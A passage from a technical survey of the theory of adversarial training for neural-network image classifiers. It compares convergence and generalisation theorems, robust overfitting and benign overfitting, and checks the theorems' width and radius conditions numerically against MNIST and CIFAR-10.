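whatever the weights $W$ are. Let $g_t=1/(1+e^{yf})$ be the size of the logistic loss's slope at the attacked input in step $t$. Each step increases the component of $W$ along $V$ by at least $\alpha c(\nu-\rho)g_t$. The squared length of $W$ grows by at most $3\alpha$ per step, so its length grows only like the square root of the number of steps. A component cannot exceed the length, and this limits the sum of all the $g_t$. If the inputs have bounded length, the average of $g_t$ falls below $\varepsilon$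 after a number of steps of order

$$\frac1{c^2(\nu-\rho)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound does not depend on the width and holds for any bounded initial weights. As $\rho$ goes to zero, it reduces to the bound for clean training, unlike the width bound of Zhang and colleagues. The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, which has $c=0$, because a neuron may be inactive and contribute nothing.

Since $g_t$ is at least $\tfrac12$ when the network misclassifies the attacked input, the best weights found during training misclassify a new attacked example with expected probability at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound holds for any attack that stays within the radius. If the attack always found the worst input, the bound would apply to the true robust error at any width.

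### An attack with a convergence guarantee

Mianjy and Arora also analyse how close PGD comes to the worst input. An attack normally takes gradient steps to increase $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z=yf$. This loss is almost flat when $z$ is large, so the steps barely move an input that the network classifies correctly and confidently. They propose that the attack instead increase the reflected loss $-\log(1+e^z)$, which is steep when $z$ is large and flattens once the network misclassifies the input. The weight update still uses the usual loss.

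Both losses increase as $z$ falls, so they have the same worst input, and their gradient steps differ only in length. In a two-class problem, the sign-based PGD of Mądry and colleagues would take identical steps with either loss. As this would suggest, Mianjy and Arora found that the choice of loss had little effect on test performance.

The reflected loss makes the attack easier to analyse because it is a concave function of the output. Suppose some permitted input $x^*$ satisfies $yf(W,x^*)\le-b\|W\|$, with $b\ge2\rho(1-c)$. Write $g(x')$ for the slope $1/(1+e^{yf(W,x')})$ at an input $x'$. The best input $\hat x$ that PGD finds in $k$ steps of size $\beta\le1/\|W\|^2$ then satisfies

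$$g(x^*)\ \le\ 2g(\hat x)+\frac{4\rho^2}{\beta k}.$$

PGD may not find the worst input, but it finds one whose slope is at least about half that of the worst input. Together with the perceptron argument, this implies that a new example has a perturbation with $yf<-b\|W\|$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. The attack needs more steps as the weights grow, and the total number of gradient computations is of order $(\nu-\rho)^{-4}\varepsilon^{-5}$ in the worst case.

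The condition on $b$ makes this result much weaker. Moving an input by $\rho$ changes the output by at most $\rho\|W\|$, so an attack cannot push a correctly classified example below $-\rho\|W\|$. If $c$ is less than $\tfrac12$, the threshold $2\rho(1-c)$ is larger than $\rho$. The bound then counts only examples that the network already misclassifies without an attack, so it gives no more information about robustness than the ordinary error rate does. Mianjy and Arora suggest lowering the threshold by using smaller output weights, but these reduce the possible change in the output by the same factor.

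At $c=1$ the network is linear, the threshold vanishes, and the theorem bounds the true robust error. With inputs of length at most 1, $\nu=0.3$ and $\rho=0.05$, the stated bound is about 23 million training steps for an expected robust error of 2%.

### The price of separability

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would suffice for data of this kind. Such a classifier has a convex loss, and the worst-case attack on it can be computed exactly. Their assumption excludes tasks such as noisy 2-XOR that require a non-linear network.

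Separability also limits the radius, even when the points are far apart. For example, $n$ orthogonal inputs of length 1 are $\sqrt2$ apart, so balls of radius 0.7 around them do not touch, and some function classifies every point in those balls correctly, whatever the labels. A linear classifier can also separate the inputs, but its largest possible margin is $1/\sqrt n$. The width-free theorem therefore allows only radii below 0.1 with 100 examples and below 0.01 with 10,000.

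## From robust training loss to robustness on new inputs

Most of the theorems so far bound an average over the $n$ training examples. Mianjy and Arora's perceptron argument also covers new examples, but only for data that a linear classifier separates with a large enough margin. For clean training, the theory is extended to new inputs partly by results on benign overfitting, in which a network fits every training label, including wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs about as well as the label noise allows. Generalisation is much less well established under attack. For some networks with weights near their random initialisation, it fails whatever the training method, because these networks cannot be robust even on their training data.

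### One gradient step against a lazy network

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the network of Du and colleagues with inputs of length 1. They consider every network in which no neuron's weights have moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from their starting values, where $C_0$ is a constant. For any given input, with probability at least $1-p$ over the random start, every such network changes its predicted class after a single gradient step of length order $1/\sqrt d$ in the input.

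The proof compares the network's output with its slope. At the start, the output is a sum of random terms and has a typical size of 0.7. Moving each neuron by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes it by at most $C_0$, so it stays bounded however large $d$ is. The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_xf=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r\ \text{active}}a_rw_r.$$

About half of the neurons are active, each $w_r$ has length about $\sqrt d$, and the signs are random, so the gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. Training hardly changes this length, because the weight changes add at most $C_0$ and only about $\sqrt m$ neurons switch on or off. A step of length $h$ against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about $h\sqrt{d/2}$. In 784 dimensions the gradient's length is about 20, so a step of about 0.05 changes the sign of an output of 1.

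By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-10p$, at least 90% of inputs are vulnerable in this way, so the robust error is at least 0.9. This holds for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, including the one that consists only of the $n$ training examples, so none of these networks has a small robust training loss either. Adversarial training therefore cannot help as long as the weights stay within the permitted distance.

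Wang, Ullah and colleagues trained such networks to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, stopping training if a neuron moved too far. All the networks had a test error below 1%. When they shrank the images to vary $d$, the smallest perturbation that changed a prediction followed $1/\sqrt d$ closely. They then used adversarial training and projected the weights back after each step. At width 1,000 and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbations were slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$.

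### Why robust networks can still lie near the start

These findings seem to contradict the proofs that a robust network exists near the starting weights. Wang, Ullah and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption about the kernel's function space may be wrong. One difference between the two settings matters a great deal, though Wang, Ullah and colleagues set it aside with others as potentially unimportant.

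The shallow network of Gao and colleagues initially outputs zero at every input, so its slope is also zero and it lacks the steep random function that the attack exploits. For linearly separable data with margin $\nu=0.3$, the robust network constructed earlier for this initialisation withstands perturbations of length almost 0.3 in any dimension, and the required $R$ does not grow with $d$, so the kernel assumption can hold.

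With an unpaired start, whether the trained network can be robust depends on the size of $R$. To withstand perturbations of length $\rho$, the output must be at least about $\rho$ times the slope, so by a rough calculation $R$ must be at least of order $\rho\sqrt d$. The fragility theorem assumes that $C_0$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, which rules out an $R$ this large. The experiments fit this explanation. For 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, robust accuracy rose sharply once neurons could move further than about $25/\sqrt m$. This threshold still shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so the robust networks were lazy too, but with a larger constant. At width 1,000 the threshold is 0.8, or 3% of a neuron's initial length.

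Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the output differently. At their starting weights, the slope is only about $m^{-1/3}\sqrt{d/2}$, which is tiny at the widths they require. If we rescale their weights to standard Gaussians, a neuron may move by $R/m^{1/6}$, which in a wide network is much further than $C_0/\sqrt m$.

| Result | Slope at the start | Largest permitted change in output | Width | Radius |
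|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ullah and colleagues | about $\sqrt{d/2}$ | constant $C_0$ | between $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$, up to constants | order $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Gao and colleagues, shallow | zero | $R$, as large as the data require | at least order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$ | balls with different labels are disjoint |
| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | about $m^{-1/3}\sqrt{d/2}$ | $R=\mathrm{poly}((n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$ | at least $\mathrm{poly}(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$ | below $s/2$ |

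If the unspecified constants are 1, there is also no width that satisfies both conditions in the first row until $d$ reaches about 3 million. For MNIST's 784 pixels, $d^{2.4}$ is about 9 million and $e^{d^{0.24}}$ is about 140. The MNIST experiments therefore support the prediction in a setting that the theorem may not cover.

### Robust overfitting

A network that reaches a small robust training loss may still do poorly on new inputs. Rice and colleagues saw test error under attack rise late in training on CIFAR-10, and called this robust overfitting. It also occurs with Euclidean attacks of radius 128/255, where stopping training early lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Against the original coordinate-wise attack, stopping early gave an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method designed to balance clean accuracy and robustness.

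*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that overfitting is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger radii. Besides early stopping, researchers have reduced overfitting with data augmentation and with penalties that favour flat regions of the loss.

There are several competing explanations. One is that robust learning can need far more labelled data than clean learning, even in simple models, as *Does Order Matter* notes. Another uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. Stability bounds usually assume that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Under attack, the gradient can jump when the worst perturbation changes, as in the example of a tie between two perturbations. Xiao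 and colleagues allow for jumps of size up to $\eta$ and get an extra error term proportional to $\eta$. *PRBench* (2025) describes this result as one of the most notable theoretical contributions. A third explanation is that networks memorise noise, and there are theorems about this for wide networks.

### Noisy labels within the attacker's reach

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* studies ordinary training with the squared loss, with attacks only at test time. The inputs are drawn from the unit cube in a fixed dimension $d$, with a density bounded above and away from zero. Each label is $f^*(x)$ plus independent noise. The adversarial risk of the trained network $f$ is the largest value of $|f(x')-f^*(x)|^2$ over points $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$, averaged over training sets and new inputs $x$.

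Suppose $f^*$ has smoothness $\tau$, which for whole numbers means roughly that it has $\tau$ square-integrable derivatives. The best rate that any method can guarantee is then of order

$$\rho^{2\min(1,\tau)}+n^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)}.$$

The second term is the usual error from learning from $n$ noisy examples. The first remains even if one knows $f^*$ exactly, because $f^*$ itself varies within the ball. For $\tau>d/2$, a sufficiently wide network attains this rate if gradient flow stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2\tau+d)}$.

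If training continues until the network fits every label, it also fits the noise. Suppose the ball of radius $\rho$ around a new input contains $N$ training points. At each of these points, the network's output is off by the noise in that label, and the attacker can choose the point with the largest error. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the largest of $N$ squared errors grows like $2\sigma^2\log N$. Since $N$ is of order $n\rho^d$, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n\rho^d)$. The theorem requires Gaussian noise, a bounded $f^*$ and $n\rho^d\to\infty$, so $\rho$ can shrink slowly as $n$ grows.

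This argument hardly depends on the kernel. The paper applies it to a modified kernel that adds a narrow spike at every training point. Haas and colleagues proved in 2023 that fitting noisy labels with this kernel is benign, meaning that the error on unperturbed new inputs still goes to zero. But the adversarial risk diverges, because the attacker can move an input onto a spike. Benign overfitting in clean training therefore does not imply robustness.

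The same lower bound holds at any finite training time beyond $n^{1+6/d}$. By then the network has fitted even the slowest direction of the Gram matrix, which corresponds to its smallest eigenvalue. The paper proves that this eigenvalue is of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. In ten dimensions, with 10,000 examples and $\tau=5.5$, the prescribed stopping time is about 120, up to constants, and the lower bound applies only after about 2.5 million. The theorems don't establish when the damage begins between these two times.

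The condition $n\rho^d\to\infty$ is also hard to meet. For uniformly distributed inputs in ten dimensions and $\rho=0.1$, it takes about 4 billion examples before the ball around a new input contains one training point on average. Many convergence theorems for adversarial training instead assume that the balls around training points do not touch. In all of the paper's experiments, adversarial risk fell and then rose, but it rose drastically only on one-dimensional data. On five-dimensional synthetic data and a diabetes data set with ten variables, it levelled off at a high value.

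The paper cites a result by Donhauser and colleagues that, in high-dimensional linear regression, fitting the data exactly can make a model vulnerable even without label noise. It also cites Fu and Wang, who showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training makes very wide networks less robust. This second result is closer to what Rice and colleagues observed, because they also trained their networks adversarially.

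### The best possible test error, with an ideal attack

Early stopping also gives a guarantee for adversarial training itself. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, train a network with one hidden ReLU layer using the logistic loss. They allow noisy labels and overlapping perturbation balls, but assume an attack that always finds the worst perturbation. They compare the network's robust loss on new inputs with the smallest that any classifier could achieve, which need not be zero.

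The output carries an extra factor $\omega$ in front of the usual $1/\sqrt m$. As in the regret proofs, there is a comparison network near the start, at distance $R/\omega$, where $R$ measures how complicated a nearly optimal robust function is. Training stops when the weights have moved more than twice this distance, and one keeps the weights with the smallest robust training loss. Up to logarithms and constants, the robust loss on new inputs exceeds that of the comparison network by

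$$\frac{R^2}{\omega^2\alpha T}+\frac{R\,(d+\sqrt{\rho m})}{\sqrt n}+\frac{R^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{\omega^{1/3}m^{1/6}},$$

apart from a factor close to 1 if $\alpha\omega^2$ is small. The first term comes from stopping after $T$ steps and the last from the linear approximation. The middle term bounds the gap between training and new inputs. For $\rho>0$ it grows with the width, so $m$ must grow more slowly than $n$. In clean training, $\rho$ is zero and this dependence on the width disappears.

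Li and Telgarsky prove that with $m=\sqrt n$, $\omega=n^{-1/6}$, $\alpha=n^{1/6}$ and $T=n$, the robust loss on new inputs converges to the best possible value as $n$ grows. For 10,000 examples, the width is only 100. Once $\sqrt n$ exceeds $d$, the network has fewer input weights than there are examples, so the result does not describe a network that overfits. Convergence may also be extremely slow, because with these choices the last term shrinks like $n^{-1/36}$, and halving it takes about 70 billion times as many examples.

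The small factor $\omega$ reduces the slope of the random starting function and lets the weights move further, much like the scaling of Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues. The fragility theorem, which assumes a fixed $C_0$ and large $d$, therefore does not refute this result, although later work has cited the theorem as an objection.

A nearly optimal robust loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal robust error. Li and Telgarsky give an example with two inputs, $1$ and $-1$, whose labels are decided by fair coin flips, and an attacker who can turn either input into the other. Predicting class 1 everywhere gives a robust error of one half. A function that equals a tiny positive number at $1$ and the negative of that number at $-1$ has almost the optimal logistic loss, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. Moving the decision threshold slightly away from zero fixes this. With the best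 threshold, the excess robust error is at most on the order of the square root of the excess robust loss.

The proof doesn't explain robust overfitting. Li and Telgarsky point out that their stopping rule keeps the weights near initialisation and probably ends training well before overfitting begins. They also leave open whether training with PGD could give a similar guarantee, even one that covers only PGD attacks.

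### When overfitting is harmless under attack

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, prove that a network can fit noisy labels robustly and still be robust on new inputs. Each input is $y\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector, $y=\pm1$ is the true class and $\xi$ is random noise with independent coordinates. A small share $\beta$ of the labels is wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or a smooth variant of the leaky ReLU, and its output starts at zero. The attack is the worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\rho$.

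A linear classifier shows why this can work. After one gradient step from zero, its weights are proportional to $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$. If few labels are wrong and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, $w$ is roughly $n\mu$ plus random noise of length $\sqrt{nd}$.

- On a training example, the example's own noise contributes about $d$ to the margin. If $d$ is much larger than $n\|\mu\|^2$, this outweighs the signal, so even a mislabelled example is fitted.
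- On a new example, the signal contributes $n\|\mu\|^2$, and the training noise causes random errors of about $\sqrt{nd}$. The prediction is usually right if $n\|\mu\|^4$ is much larger than $d$.
- An attack on the new example lowers the margin by $\rho\|w\|$, or about $\rho\sqrt{nd}$. The signal survives if $\rho$ is below $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$.

With 100 examples, 100,000 dimensions and $\|\mu\|=15$, the last limit is about 7. Two noise vectors are then about 450 apart, so an attacker cannot move a new input near a mislabelled example, which was possible in the fixed-dimensional theorem above.

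The theorem for neural networks has the same form. The dimension must be at least of order $n\|\mu\|^2$ and of order $n^2$, up to logarithms and a further condition on $\rho$ that Wang, Zhang and Arora say one can drop. The signal must be strong enough, the starting weights and the step size small, and $\rho$ at most $\|\mu\|$. Adversarial training then classifies every perturbed training example according to its given label and drives the robust training loss to zero. For a constant $C$ and radii up to $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}/C$, the robust error on new inputs is at most

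$$\beta+2\exp\!\left(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{\rho}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

where $c$ depends on the noise distribution. For ReLU networks, the width only has to be of order $\log n$. No classifier can do well for $\rho\ge\|\mu\|$, because the attacker can then remove the signal, and the robust error is at least one half.

In Wang, Zhang and Arora's experiments on synthetic data with 100 training examples and 10% wrong labels, robust training accuracy reached 100%, and robust test error approached 10% when the signal was strong enough. They see no contradiction with robust overfitting, since they assume a special kind of data and a limited perturbation radius. Their proof relies on adversarial training staying close to clean training, which would also fit the milder overfitting on CIFAR-10 at small radii.

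*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a simplified vision transformer. The network splits an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight them. In each example, one patch contains one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length $\|\mu\|$, and the other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels are always correct, so overfitting means fitting the noise patches. The attacker can move every patch by up to $\rho$.

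The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$ and on the radius:

| Radius | Condition on the data | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| up to order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least a constant | attention learns to favour the signal, much as in clean training |
| between that and a constant times $\|\mu\|$ | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order $1/\varepsilon$ | attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model |
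| at least $\|\mu\|$ | any | every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.25 |

Here $d_h$ is the internal dimension of the attention mechanism. In the first two cases, the robust training loss falls to $\varepsilon$ and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(1-\rho/\|\mu\|)^2\big).$$

The linear case takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.

The midpoint between the two signal vectors is $\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$ from each. At any radius above about $0.71\|\mu\|$, an attacker can therefore turn examples of both classes into the same input, and no classifier can have a robust error below one half. This limit is lower than the one Zhang, Ding and colleagues call almost tight. The constant in the second row must be small enough to keep the radius below $\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$.

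In the synthetic experiments, the boundary between high and low test accuracy followed a constant value of $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, and a similar pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise. But the experiments are far outside the theorem's conditions, which require the dimension $d$ to be at least of order $n^4/\varepsilon^4$. With 22 examples and a target loss of 0.01, that is more than $10^{13}$ dimensions, whereas the synthetic patches had 1,024.

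## How the theorems' conditions compare with practical networks

The main convergence theorems require conditions far from those of practical networks, though the size of the gap varies widely between theorems. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and a perturbation radius of 0 means the theorem covers ordinary training.

| Theorem | Network | Data | Width | Radius | Steps | Guarantee |
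|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | no parallel inputs | $n^6/(\lambda_0^4p^3)$ | 0 | $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ | clean loss, at every step |
| Ji and Telgarsky | one hidden ReLU layer | margin $\mu$ | $1/\mu^8$ | 0 | $1/(\mu^2\varepsilon)$ | average clean loss |
| Gao and colleagues, deep | $H$ trained ReLU layers, with projection | a robust network within $R$ | $\max(R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7,d^2)$ | balls with different labels disjoint | $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | smallest loss under the training attack |
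| Gao and colleagues, shallow | one hidden layer, smooth activation | a robust network within $R$ | $R^4/\varepsilon^2$ | balls with different labels disjoint | $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ at the smallest width | smallest loss under the training attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | separation $\gamma>0$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$ | below $s/2$ | $\mathrm{poly}((n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma})$ | smallest loss under the training attack |
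| Wang and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | no parallel perturbed inputs | $n^8d^3/(\lambda_0^4p^4)$ as $\rho\to0$ | $p^2\lambda_0^2/(d^{2.5}n^4)$ | gradient flow | zero certified training error |
| Mianjy and Arora | one hidden leaky ReLU layer | linear classifier with margin $\nu$ | any | below $\nu$ | $1/(c^2(\nu-\rho)^2\varepsilon^2)$ | error on new examples under the training attack |

### Numbers for certified training

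Most of the proofs leave at least some constants unspecified. Setting the unknown ones to 1 gives orders of magnitude, which is enough here.

Take $n=10{,}000$ images, slightly fewer than the twos and fives in MNIST, with $d=784$, $p=0.1$ and $\lambda_0=1$. The inequality at the end of Wang and colleagues' proof then allows

$$\rho<\frac{p^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}n^4}\approx6\times10^{-26}.$$

In 64-bit arithmetic, a change much smaller than $10^{-16}$ to a number close to 1 is lost to rounding, so this perturbation would have no effect. Even at $\rho=0$, the same analysis requires a width of about $5\times10^{44}$.

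Both numbers depend strongly on $\lambda_0$. The smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix cannot exceed its smallest diagonal entry, which for tiny $\rho$ is half the squared length of an image. If no pixel exceeds 1, $\lambda_0$ is therefore at most 392.

| $\lambda_0$ | Largest radius | Width at $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 392 | $9\times10^{-21}$ | $2\times10^{34}$ |
| 1 | $6\times10^{-26}$ | $5\times10^{44}$ |
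| 0.01 | $6\times10^{-30}$ | $5\times10^{52}$ |

The case in the first row cannot occur, because $\lambda_0$ could equal 392 only if every image were entirely white, but the images would then be identical and $\lambda_0$ would be zero. Correcting the proof for inputs with norm greater than 1 makes the conditions even stricter, with radii up to 28 times smaller and widths up to 784 times larger.

The proof also allows far less weight movement than certification requires. With $\lambda_0=1$, each neuron can move only about $5\times10^{-14}$ from its start. At $\rho=0.04$, certifying an average image requires an average movement of about 1.1, as calculated earlier.

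### Numbers for adversarial training

For the random inputs that Zhang and colleagues consider, about $\sqrt{1.5}$ apart, and a radius of $1/20$, $\gamma$ is about 1.38. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression in their theorem looks harmless:

$$\Big(\frac n\varepsilon\Big)^{1/\gamma}\approx14{,}000.$$

The difficulty is in the unspecified polynomial. By the earlier formulas, the bump at each training point has degree $D\approx296$, and the bound on its coefficients, $2^{6D}/\gamma$, is of order $10^{534}$, roughly the 129th power of 14,000. If the coefficients were this large, the robust network's distance $R$ from its initialisation would be at least as large. The linear approximation would then require a width of order $R^{12}$, or more than $10^{6400}$, and training would take over $10^{1000}$ steps.

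Some of this is easy to remove. The published proof multiplies the polynomial's argument by 2 where its stated range requires division by 2. With the correct factor, the bound on the coefficients falls to about $2^{4D}$, or $10^{356}$. If the polynomial also stays between $-1$ and $1$ on the whole interval $[-1,1]$, a classical inequality limits its coefficients to about $10^{113}$. Even with this smaller number in place of $R$, the width exceeds $10^{1300}$, so tightening the coefficient bound does not make the construction practical.

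The results of Gao and colleagues range more widely because $R$ depends on the data. Their explicit width for the squared ReLU, $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, is $10^{785}$ for MNIST images and $\varepsilon=0.1$, before the constant that depends on the data. But if a linear classifier separates the inputs with margin 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.05, the construction given earlier needs only $R\approx18$. The shallow theorem then asks for

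$$\frac{R^4}{\varepsilon^2}\approx10^7$$

neurons and about 34,000 steps. A network with ten million hidden neurons and 784 inputs has about 9 billion input weights, which is large but possible. Such data hardly need a neural network, however.

The required width grows quickly with depth. With the same $R$ and ten trained layers, the deep theorem requires a width of about $2\times10^{34}$, and doubling the number of layers multiplies that width by 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis uses only the architecture's width, and that extra depth can therefore only make the bound worse.

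The conditions in the theorems on ordinary training are also far from practice. For inputs of length 1, $\lambda_0$ is at most $\tfrac12$, so with 10,000 examples and $p=0.1$, the theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width at least of order $10^{28}$.

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem requires polylogarithmic width, which is usually regarded as mild compared with the other theorems' conditions. They give explicit constants, so one can calculate the bound exactly. Their margin $\mu$ cannot exceed $\tfrac12$, because a random neuron is active on a given input only half the time. For 50,000 examples and $p=\varepsilon=0.1$, the required width is therefore at least 1.4 billion. A margin of 0.1 raises it to about $5\times10^{14}$.

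### What a sufficient condition leaves open

All these widths are sufficient, but none of the theorems implies that a narrower network fails. The experiment of Du and colleagues on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions shows how loose such a condition can be. For data of this kind $\lambda_0$ is close to $\tfrac14$, so with $p=0.1$ the theorem requires about $3\times10^{23}$ neurons, more than any computer could store. Gradient descent still reduced the loss at the widths they tried.

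These proofs take worst-case sums over all entries of the Gram matrix several times, and each sum brings in the square of the number of examples. The failure probability contributes less, accounting at $p=0.1$ for three of the 28 orders of magnitude in the clean bound and four of the 44 in the bound for certified training. Du and colleagues say they chose the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and they expect better tools to reduce the required width.

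A 2016 result by Soudry and Carmon suggests how far the required width might fall. They proved that when a network with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs has at least as many input weights as training examples ($md \ge n$), the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss has a gradient. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, that takes 17 neurons. But the loss also has kinks, and nobody has shown that gradient descent ends at a minimum away from them, so 17 should not be read as a prediction of the required width, and neither should $10^{28}$.

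Zhang and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain why adversarial training reaches a small loss in practice. Given the numbers above, that is hard to accept for the theorem as it stands. The mechanism in the proof, a nearly linear network combined with a regret bound, could still operate in much smaller networks, but measurements are needed to tell whether it does.

### How far apart the training images are

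Comparing the separation condition with real images requires converting the attack radius to the scale used in the theorem. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each of the 3,072 values by up to $8/255$, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. Judging by the data set's average brightness and contrast, a typical image has a length of about 30. Zhang and colleagues scale inputs to length 1 and set the last coordinate to $\tfrac12$, which leaves a length of about 0.87 for the image itself. On that scale the perturbation has a length of at most about 0.05, so their radius of $1/20$ is realistic.

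The distance $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$ is less realistic. Photographs have only non-negative pixel values and share an average brightness, so their vectors point in similar directions. The same averages give a typical distance of about 0.57 between two CIFAR-10 images on this scale. If every pair were that far apart, $\gamma$ would be about 0.27 and the polynomial's degree would be about 1,500 instead of 296. But the condition depends on the distance $s$ between the closest pair. At $s=0.3$ the degree is about 6,800, and below $s=0.1$ the theorem no longer applies.

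Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They concluded that probably only a very small fraction of images have a neighbour that is too close. Even if none of the 500 had such a neighbour, up to 0.6% of the images, or 300 in the full training set, could still have one at the 95% confidence level. The proposed remedy is to drop such images and count them as errors, which weakens the guarantee only slightly.

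Overlapping balls do not harm a classifier when the two examples have the same label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, therefore measured distances between images of different classes, using the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest such distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, more than three times the 0.063 at which boxes of radius $8/255$ touch. This supports the condition of Gao and colleagues, which allows perturbation sets of any shape. It does not establish the Euclidean condition, because two images can differ by 0.212 in one coordinate and hardly at all in the others.

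On MNIST, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two images with different labels is 0.737. The perturbation boxes around these images do not overlap at radius 0.3, but two boxes with different labels do at 0.4, the largest radius that Gowal and colleagues used. No network of any width can classify every point in both boxes correctly, so zero robust training error is impossible at that radius.

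### How large robust networks are

In 2018 Du and colleagues cited ordinary training with about 100 times as many parameters as examples. Robust networks have since become larger, but their training sets have grown faster. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added 50 million generated images to CIFAR-10. Their largest network had 70 layers and about 267 million parameters, or roughly five per training image. It classified 70.7% of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks at radius $8/255$.

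This network is overparameterised only in a weak sense. Its widest layers have 1,024 channels (a channel is a feature computed at every position in the image), while the theorems require widths of at least many millions. The product $nd$, which appears in the lower bounds on robust fitting, is about $1.5\times10^{11}$, more than 500 times the number of parameters. This does not contradict those bounds, which concern arbitrary or noisy labels. There is also less reason to fit each image individually when training on 50 million of them.

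Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network, with about 366 million parameters, reached 74% accuracy under attack. They predict from fitted curves that this accuracy will keep rising slowly with scale and level off near 90%. People shown the attacked images also reached only about 90%, because some perturbations had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fitted.

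That finding bears on the assumption behind every robust loss that each permitted perturbation preserves the correct label. Disjoint boxes around the training images don't guarantee this, so a network can satisfy the theorems and still learn a label that a person would reject at some points in a box.

Certified training uses smaller networks and achieves much lower accuracy. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with about 17 million parameters. They could certify 35.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius $8/255$, hardly more than the 35.0% that Shi, Wang and colleagues achieved in 2021. In the theorem on certified training, zero certified error on the training set implies that the bounds no longer understate the network's robustness on that set, but certified training on photographs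 at this radius is far from achieving this.

### What happens when a network gets wider

Published models differ in data and training methods as well as width, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of width. Mądry and colleagues isolated it better on CIFAR-10 by training one residual network at its normal width and another ten times wider. Under PGD training, the loss on attacked training images was about 1.1 for the narrow network and 0.02 for the wide one. The extra width made little difference in clean training, where both networks reached a loss of about 0.004.

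This points in the same direction as the theorems, which require more width for adversarial training than for ordinary training. However, the increase can be modest. Making the network ten times wider brought the robust training loss below every target used in the calculations above, with the width still in the hundreds of channels.

On test images, accuracy under PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Gao and colleagues also observe that, in the literature generally, greater capacity lowers the robust training loss but improves robustness on new inputs much less.

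*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) splits robust test accuracy into accuracy on unperturbed images and the stability of predictions under attack. When only the width changed, wider networks were more accurate on unperturbed images but less stable, so robust accuracy could fall. A heavier penalty on changes in the output under attack restored the wider networks' advantage.

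Wu, Chen and colleagues use an argument based on the neural tangent kernel to trace the loss of stability to the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. They argue that this slope tends to increase with width, whereas in the fragility theorem for lazy training it grows with the input dimension.

Mao and colleagues' width experiments on certified training, described earlier, gave a similar pattern of larger gains on training images than on test images.

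### How far the kernel moves

The lazy-training proofs require the neural tangent kernel to stay almost fixed during training. One can check this, without knowing any constants, by measuring the kernel of a finite network as it trains.

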